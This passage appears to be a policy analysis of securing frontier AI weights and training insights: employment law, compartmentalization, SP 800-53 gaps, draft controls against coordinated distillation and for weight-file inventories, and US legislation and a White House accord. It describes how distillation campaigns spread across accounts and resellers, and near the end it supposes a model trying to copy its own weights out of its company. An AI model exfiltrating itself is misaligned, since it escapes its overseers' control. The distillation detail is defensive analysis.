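In California, where many leading AI developers are based, a company usually cannot keep a former researcher's knowledge from competitors by forbidding the researcher to work for them. State law voids contracts that prevent people from practicing their profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, the law has applied even if the employee signed the contract in another state. California courts also refuse to block someone from taking a job just because they would inevitably use what they know.

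Nondisclosure agreements remain enforceable unless they are so broad that they keep someone from working in the field, but they are hard to apply to training insights. A researcher who has learned that a certain data mixture works badly will avoid it in their next job, perhaps without thinking about it, and the former employer cannot see this. Trade secret law offers a remedy if the employer can prove misuse.

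SP 800-53 can't override these limits. Two enhancements, PS-4(1) and PS-6(3), require an organization to tell people about post-employment requirements, but only "legally binding" ones, and neither enhancement is in a baseline. Thiergart and colleagues include post-employment restrictions at their highest sensitivity level. A California developer could probably use such restrictions to protect confidential information, but not to keep someone from joining a rival.

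The law also restricts monitoring and background checks. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether their monitoring is feasible in states with strict rules, and cite California's laws on privacy and background checks and Illinois's law on biometric data.

A developer can still pay people to stay. If a method saves $200 million on every model, large bonuses for the few people who fully understand it would be cheap by comparison. Bonuses won't keep someone who leaves over a disagreement about the company's direction.

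### Dividing the knowledge

A developer can try to limit how much any one person learns, since it can't erase what people know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this practice, called compartmentalization, the central principle of their five security levels. They describe a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how that data affects another team's secret training recipe.

Without compartments, when an employee needs part of another team's training recipe, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team's leader gives her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, someone with access to the recipe writes a summary that omits the techniques, and the company logs the transfer. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and her copy carries a hidden mark that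 would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, she doesn't know who is on the other team, and the summary reaches her on a drive that two people hand over together.

Suppose the developer has three secret methods, each of which cuts computing costs by 30%. If their effects multiply, someone who knows all three can cut costs by a factor of 2.9, while someone who knows only one can cut them by a factor of 1.4. Compartments would therefore greatly reduce what a single spy or departing researcher could take. But the people who combine the methods to train a model would still know all three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from different areas, which makes strict separation especially hard.

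Compartmentalization could seriously hinder research. Ten compartments create 45 pairs of teams that may need something from each other. Teams that can't read one another's records will also repeat failed experiments. At the higher levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters on site, which could drive away the people whose knowledge the company wants to protect.

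As a rough calculation, suppose compartments slow the developer's research by 10%, or about a tenth of a year of progress annually. If stealing a method with *k* = 3 gives a rival a year of progress, the compartments preserve the developer's lead only if they prevent at least one such theft every ten years. A developer targeted by a major intelligence service might well expect that many thefts, but a smaller company that mostly uses published methods probably wouldn't.

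The experts in the RAND study largely agreed on the first two levels, which consist mostly of ordinary good practice. They disagreed about whether the more disruptive measures were worth it for a particular company, though both sides generally accepted that the security was needed and would be expensive.

Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Outside researchers can't find flaws in a training method they have never seen, and other developers can't adopt a safer one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is an example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that anyone who had stolen it before publication could have made every later language model more useful and better aligned with what people want. Its inventors published it, and the whole industry benefited.

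Compartments can have the same effect inside a company. A safety team without access to the training recipe can't judge whether the recipe rewards a model for deceiving its graders. A developer could publish methods that mainly improve safety and keep secret those that mainly save money, but many methods do both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should share, and they call the wider question highly contested.

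### Where the SL5 draft's protection stops

Thiergart and colleagues count AI research and software among the critical assets if they could help an adversary develop comparable models. The isolated network therefore protects research code and documents too, and staff can use it only from rooms built to resist eavesdropping. But some of the construction rules are optional, depending on whether the organization wants protection only against theft of weights and keys or also against threats such as sabotage and theft of algorithms.

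Researchers and AI agents develop and test new methods outside the weight enclaves, where the outbound limit doesn't apply and the rules for running code are looser. This is a sensible compromise, since a limit low enough to protect a page of text would stop all work. But it means that protecting insights depends on the isolation of the whole network and on the people who use it.

The sensitivity levels also focus on weights. Thiergart and colleagues assign them by a person's access to protected models and critical infrastructure, and don't mention knowledge of training methods. A researcher who invents a valuable method but never handles weights could therefore be assigned a level with no post-employment restrictions. That person would need an escort in the protected rooms, but an escort can't stop them from sharing what they remember after they leave.

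The draft has no entries for AC-6, PS-4 or PS-7. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues expect organizations to also apply most controls from existing high-security baselines. Still, a developer that relies on the draft will have to write its own guidance on suppliers and departing staff.

Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private background checks are good enough against the most capable states. A company can interview references and search public records, but it can't consult intelligence files. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting programs. That could make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place a spy among the researchers, but it would not stop an honest researcher from taking the same knowledge to a competitor.

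## Writing new controls and assigning what they cannot reach

SP 800-53 already has a usable control for most threats to model weights, but the control usually lacks a value, a defined scope or a place in the High baseline.

| Threat | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses a stolen administrator password | Covered | Nothing |
| An administrator copies weights they may read | Not selected | AC-3(2), approval by two people |
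| A competitor distills the model through many accounts | Needs tailoring | Limits on groups of linked accounts |
| A competitor buys other customers' answers | Out of reach | Any control over answers that customers hold |
| Someone computes the last layer from API answers | Needs tailoring | A ban on combining token biases with log-probabilities |
| Someone takes an adapter or a compressed copy | Needs tailoring | An inventory that names derived files |
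| Another program reads leftover accelerator memory | Covered | Nothing |
| The host reads accelerator memory | Needs tailoring | The host and accelerator named as separate domains, and a chip that fully complies |
| Someone taps PCIe or NVLink | Needs tailoring | A statement that "transmission" includes these links |
| A technician attaches a device to a server | Needs tailoring | Tamper protection wherever weights are unencrypted, and a product that provides it |
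| Timing or stray signals leak data | Not selected | SC-31 and PE-19 |
| Weights leave slowly through an approved connection | Missing | A maximum outbound rate |
| A server hides weights in its answers | Needs tailoring | Replay checks under SI-4(18) |
| An employee copies training documents they may read | Not selected | PM-12, an insider threat program |
| A supplier or a conversation reveals a method | Needs tailoring | SC-38, with measures for suppliers, talks and job advertisements |
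| A product reveals a method, or a former employee remembers it | Out of reach | Any way to take the knowledge back |

A developer could fill many of these gaps itself when it tailors the baseline. But a developer that leaves out the important values can still pass an assessment. New control text would give the assessor a reason to fail that developer.

### Wording that an assessor can test

NIST's companion to the catalog, SP 800-53A, tells assessors how to check each control. It divides a control into statements that are true or false of the organization. For AC-2(12), for instance, assessors determine whether the organization has defined atypical usage and whether it monitors accounts for such usage. They do this by examining records, interviewing staff and testing the system.

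A control that works with this method has to specify who must act and what they must do, with blanks for values that differ between organizations. The required act should leave evidence. The control should also include a test that a badly protected developer would fail, and this test is the hardest part to write.

The control's text should also limit which values a developer can choose when a bad value would make the control useless. Otherwise, a developer could choose such a value and still pass an assessment.

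### A draft control on coordinated extraction

If NIST added a control that read "The organization detects and prevents large-scale distillation of its models," a developer could comply by setting an alarm for any account that sends 100,000 requests in a day. Accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged about 850 requests each on the busiest day, so the alarm would probably not have gone off. The developer could then show the assessor an empty log as evidence that nobody was distilling its model. The assessor could not verify "prevents" either, because nobody can show that copying did not happen.

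The following repair would be a new enhancement to SI-4. It is an illustration, not NIST text.

> **Illustration: SI-4, Coordinated Extraction**
>
> The team that operates the model service must:
>
> a. Link accounts every [frequency] by [signals, including payment method, network address and prompt similarity], across the developer's own API and all authorized resellers.
>
> b. Add up each linked group's requests for [protected skills] over [periods, at least one of which is 30 days or longer].
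>
> c. Investigate every group whose total exceeds [threshold], and within [time] either restrict the group or record why it did not. The threshold must not exceed the number of answers that noticeably improved a student model in the developer's own trials.
>
> d. Obtain from each reseller a lasting identifier for every end customer, or count all of that reseller's traffic as one group.
>
> e. Run a mock campaign every [frequency], and link at least [share] of its accounts before it reaches the threshold.
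>
> f. Review within [time] any restriction that a customer disputes.

The limit in (c) prevents the developer from setting the threshold so high that a campaign would succeed before reaching it. If the developer's trials show that 100,000 answers make a student model clearly better at fixing bugs, it can't set the threshold at a million. The trials cost money, so a small developer might reasonably use a larger company's results.

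| Method | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Examine | Compare the threshold with the trial results, and read the reseller contracts and a sample of closed cases |
| Interview | Ask investigators to explain one restriction and one decision not to restrict |
| Test | Run a mock campaign without telling the investigators when it will start |

For the test, the assessor might open 300 accounts, some directly and some through two resellers, and send 40 requests a day from each. No account would look unusual by itself. After 14 days, the accounts would have sent 168,000 requests, slightly more than the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. At 3 cents an answer, the campaign would cost about $5,000. If the threshold were 100,000 requests, the investigators would have until the ninth day to link the accounts.

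An honest company could also pass the threshold, which is why (c) calls for an investigation and not an automatic ban.

The signals in the draft resemble those in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283, 2026). As introduced, the bill lets officials infer the purpose of queries from their volume, their coordination, their concentration on particular skills, and the use of multiple accounts. It also lists a match with another model's development schedule. The draft control omits this last signal because a developer rarely knows a rival's schedule and honest customers also rush to use new models.

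A distiller could still escape detection by using unrelated payment methods and varied prompts. Resellers that operate in secret won't sign a contract to identify their customers, so (d) covers only authorized resellers.

### A draft control on files that can rebuild the weights

The requirement to "maintain an inventory of model weights" is less strict than it sounds, because a developer could comply with a spreadsheet that lists only the production file.

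The fix defines the scope by what someone could do with a file. CM-12(1), an enhancement in the High baseline, already requires organizations to use automated tools to locate information they name, and this example specifies what to look for.

> **Illustration: CM-12, Files That Can Rebuild Model Weights**
>
> The owner of each protected model must:
>
> a. Configure all software to register, within [time], every checkpoint, serving file, adapter, merged model, compressed copy or backup that it creates or copies.
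>
> b. Register any other file or set of files from which someone could rebuild [amount] of the weights, alone or together with public or customer-held files.
>
> c. Record each file's location, parent model, harm rating, permitted readers and deletion date.
>
> d. Search [storage systems, including laptops and partner clouds] every [frequency] for unregistered files that appear to contain weights, including files as small as the smallest protected adapter.
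>
> e. Register or delete each unregistered file within [time], and correct the software or procedure that produced it.

Item (b) covers files that people don't usually think of as weights. For example, when a serving program crashes, the operating system may save the contents of its memory to disk so that engineers can find the cause. That file can contain decrypted weights, and an engineer might send it to a software vendor for help. Item (b) also covers a set of merged models that are individually harmless but together would reveal their shared base model.

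The assessor should trace some inventory entries to their files to check that the entries are accurate, and trace some stored files back to their entries to check that the inventory is complete. The second check matters more here. The assessor can also ask an engineer to make a 4-bit copy, rename an adapter and split a checkpoint into pieces, then see whether all three appear in the inventory within the required time.

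An assessor can fail a developer for an unregistered file found in a random sample, but a clean sample isn't enough to pass it. If an assessor checks 300 randomly chosen large files and finds all of them registered, the assessor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the developer's large files are unregistered. In a company with 50,000 such files, that could still leave nearly 500 unregistered, any one of which might be a complete model. The developer therefore needs the full search in (d).

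A search can recognize common weight formats and files of numbers with the statistical pattern typical of weights, but it can't recognize an encrypted copy. The control is therefore good at finding copies that staff forgot but poor at finding ones that a thief has hidden.

The missing outbound limit could take the same form. The network's owner would divide the size of the smallest copy of the weights that the limit is meant to protect by [shortest acceptable time for a theft], and set the maximum outbound rate at or below the result. An assessor would test the limit by trying to send data faster.

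### Overlays or a separate standard

People who agree on the content of these requirements may still disagree about where to publish them. NIST, the Foundation for American Innovation and the SL5 Task Force, which wrote the SL5 draft, favor overlays on the SP 800-53 catalog. NIST argues that many organizations already implement SP 800-53 and have procedures for planning and assessing its controls, so an overlay lets them build on that work. Thiergart and colleagues also expect overlays to be easier for organizations that already use the catalog.

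The foundation is concerned that, until there is an agreed set of controls, developers will either treat an AI cluster like any other data center or improvise, leaving outsiders with no consistent way to judge the result.

IAPS instead recommends a separate standard for AI data centers, because none exists and the facilities have distinct vulnerabilities. The standard would start with current best practice and later add levels strong enough to withstand state attackers. Governments could make compliance a condition of procurement or exports, and companies could use it to demonstrate their security to investors, insurers and customers. An insurer would probably find a named level more useful than a statement that a developer follows the High baseline with several dozen adjustments. IAPS also wants to influence the design of data centers before construction, since adding protection later is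 harder and more expensive.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The foundation presents its overlay as a near-term measure until someone develops an AI-specific data center standard. The SL5 draft puts its construction rules in a separate chapter because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, they have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53. IAPS would have NIST's own Computer Security Division write the new standard.

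An overlay seems the better place for both draft controls, because they concern accounts and files and would work the same way in any building. A data center standard would also be an odd place for rules about resellers or departing researchers. A separate standard makes more sense for shielding, tamper-resistant chips and site layout, because builders and chip makers don't normally work from SP 800-53. That standard should refer to SP 800-53 for everything else, or a developer that sells to federal agencies could have to undergo two assessments of the same firewall.

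Neither format will help soon. NIST's overlays are unfinished, and a new standard would start even further behind.

### Contracts and trade secret law

Terms of service give a developer grounds to close a distiller's account and sue for breach of contract. They bind only those who accepted them, so a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may not have breached any contract with the developer.

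Trade secret law suits cases of stolen weights and documents, as Ding's convictions show, but it is less suited to distillation. US law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, which helps against someone who opened accounts under false names. But it permits reverse engineering, and the developer would have to explain how answers it sold to millions of customers contained a secret. The developer would also have to link those answers to the rival model's abilities. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an account of the American debate from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes this as difficult and reports that prosecutors have trouble reaching people abroad under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

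The White House has reached a similar conclusion. A memo known as NSTM-4 describes foreign distillation as a national security threat and both laws as inadequate against large campaigns, according to a report from Taipei by 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*.

American developers are in an awkward position when they object to distillation. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that they face several lawsuits from media organizations, artists and others who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment. A developer can distinguish distillation attacks from its own training by pointing to false accounts and broken contracts, but it will have more trouble arguing that learning from someone else's text is wrong in itself.

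### Sharing signs of a campaign

A developer sees only the requests that reach its own service. If each of three developers investigates at 100,000 requests, a distiller can send 90,000 to each and collect 270,000 answers without triggering an investigation. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies divide their campaigns among providers for this reason. Developers could counter this by sharing payment details, network addresses and the wording of repeated prompts, but they would have to leave out honest customers' questions.

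Competitors that exchange information about customers also take a legal risk. If three leading developers compare lists and then refuse the same customer, the refusal can look like a boycott, which antitrust law may forbid.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption as an amendment to the annual defense bill. It would let companies exchange information in good faith about AI security risks, and it expressly counts systematic querying to distill a model as unauthorized access (Congressional Record, 2026). Security would have to be the only purpose of the exchange, and a company that was sued would have to prove it met the conditions. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", which left it available for later consideration.

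The exemption for sharing information would not permit price-fixing or boycotts. Companies could warn one another about a suspicious payment card, but each would be safest deciding separately whether to close the account.

A government agency could also collect the warnings and pass them on. H.R. 8283 would have the Department of Commerce share threat information with American model owners. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the extra work at the equivalent of five full-time employees and the cost at $35 million through 2031. That is enough to run an information exchange, but probably not to investigate many campaigns.

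### Identity checks by cloud companies and resellers

Often only cloud companies and resellers know who is sending a request. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and the Remote Access Security Act would impose similar duties on American cloud providers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, says the bill would also restrict Chinese-affiliated companies' remote access to American AI computing power.

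That bill targets companies that rent out chips, but a distiller mainly buys a model's answers. The bill might make it harder to train the student model if the distiller planned to use American chips. It would do less about a reseller that rents out no chips and only passes questions to a model. A cloud company that rents out chips and also sells model access could run the same checks on both kinds of customer, and a developer could require this in its contract.

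Resellers can get past these checks just as they get past a developer's own. No identity check can stop the sale of old conversations, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes as an elusive route.

### Export controls and sanctions

The U.S. government can punish a foreign company even if no American court can reach it. If the Commerce Department puts the company on its Entity List, suppliers need a license to send it American technology. Blocking sanctions freeze its assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. These penalties can hurt a company that needs American chips, software or customers. But they do not remove what its models have already learned, and a distiller can buy answers through a company that is not on any list.

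H.R. 8283 would apply such penalties to distillers. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on April 15, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill had not become law by November 15, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it and the government to add the accused Chinese companies to the Entity List in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

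As introduced, the bill's definition covers anyone who extracts a model's capabilities and either evades access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Another clause extends "entity of concern" to any foreign person who makes such an attack, so a researcher in Paris who broke a chatbot's terms by training a small model on its answers could qualify. 何 reports criticism that private terms vary too much and change too often to be a basis for federal sanctions. Critics would require deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

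However, the definition depends on "querying", and a company that buys finished transcripts sends no queries. The bill as introduced may therefore not cover the only form of distillation that is entirely beyond the developer's controls. Congress could fix this by covering anyone who knowingly buys answers that someone else obtained through fraud.

CBO expects the bill to affect very few additional people and entities. The bill could still change the behavior of a handful of large companies, and that would be enough because the government has named only six. Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese AI models. American companies that sell or manufacture in China would be exposed to those countermeasures.

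The executive branch has so far relied heavily on public accusations. In July 2026, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). NSA, CISA and the FBI issued their advisory in September.

A newer House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. The draft control on coordinated extraction would fit well in such a standard. The control applies regardless of nationality because a developer that has just linked 300 accounts to each other usually doesn't know which country is behind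 them.

### What a developer chooses to release

The surest protection against distillation is not to sell access to a model's outputs. A developer could keep its trillion-parameter model for internal research and sell access to a smaller one, so that rivals can distill only the weaker model. It could also delay releasing its best model. At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate, a model released six months late is already behind the leading one by a factor of nearly four in effective compute.

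The developer gives up six months of sales, and its customers may go to a competitor that didn't wait. Outside researchers also lose the chance to find the model's faults. A developer can give up less by leaving log-probabilities out of its API, removing a method from a paper, or offering the model's most sensitive skills only to customers it has checked in person.

Competitors could reduce the commercial pressure by agreeing to delay releases, but antitrust law discourages such agreements. The Schiff–Banks amendment would let companies coordinate a delay to reduce a serious AI security risk if they first gave the Attorney General written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they were acting in bad faith. This exemption could be useful if a model had dangerous abilities and several companies were about to release similar ones.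 It would also tempt companies to describe an ordinary delay as a security measure.

None of these measures help protect a method that becomes obvious as soon as a product works. The developer can only decide whether releasing the product is worth revealing the method.

### Who could require any of this

SP 800-53 is voluntary for private developers, so any obligation to follow it must come from another source. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American regimes that require companies in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to adopt security standards, and described four approaches for AI. Their ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement.

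| Approach | Who would run it | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for high-risk developers | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | High | High | High |
| Approval of AI developers for federal use | The General Services Administration, through an extension of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium with outside assessors | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
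| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Low | Low | Low |

The mandatory standards are the only option that would cover every high-risk developer, but Congress would have to create them. Under these standards, a regulator could inspect sites, test defenses and suspend operations. Mitch and colleagues do not recommend a single approach, because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become and how much one trusts the market to provide security.

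Procurement is the quickest way to make new controls binding, because the mechanisms already exist. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that contracts and FedRAMP already make SP 800-53 binding on companies that sell to the government. It says NIST's draft on AI data centers, which is also voluntary, could become binding in the same way.

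However, a contract covers only the system that serves the government. A developer could give federal agencies their own copy of the model in a well-protected cloud and draw the authorization boundary around it. The same weights would remain in the developer's training cluster and on its commercial servers, where the contract might require nothing. An agency that cares about theft should therefore ask about every copy of the model it is buying, and the inventory in the draft control would list them.

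Private companies can impose requirements too. An insurer could charge a developer more for lacking an outbound limit, and a developer can refuse to put its weights in a partner's cloud until the partner meets its standards.

The White House has so far preferred agreements to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that when it announced its accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the administration was also considering whether to make the framework binding.

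The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are also to announce a process for putting internal controls in place by that date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

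These controls mainly address model behavior rather than theft. The White House describes their purpose as making sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could check that carefully without asking how many checkpoints the company has or who can read them. The controls might help against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company, since that would be unexpected access, but they would do little against a bribed administrator or 300 coordinated customer accounts.

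The six companies could still go further by including an inventory of weight files and a test for coordinated extraction in the January standards and asking the auditors to check both. The inventory should come first, because an auditor can't judge how well a company protects copies it doesn't know it has.
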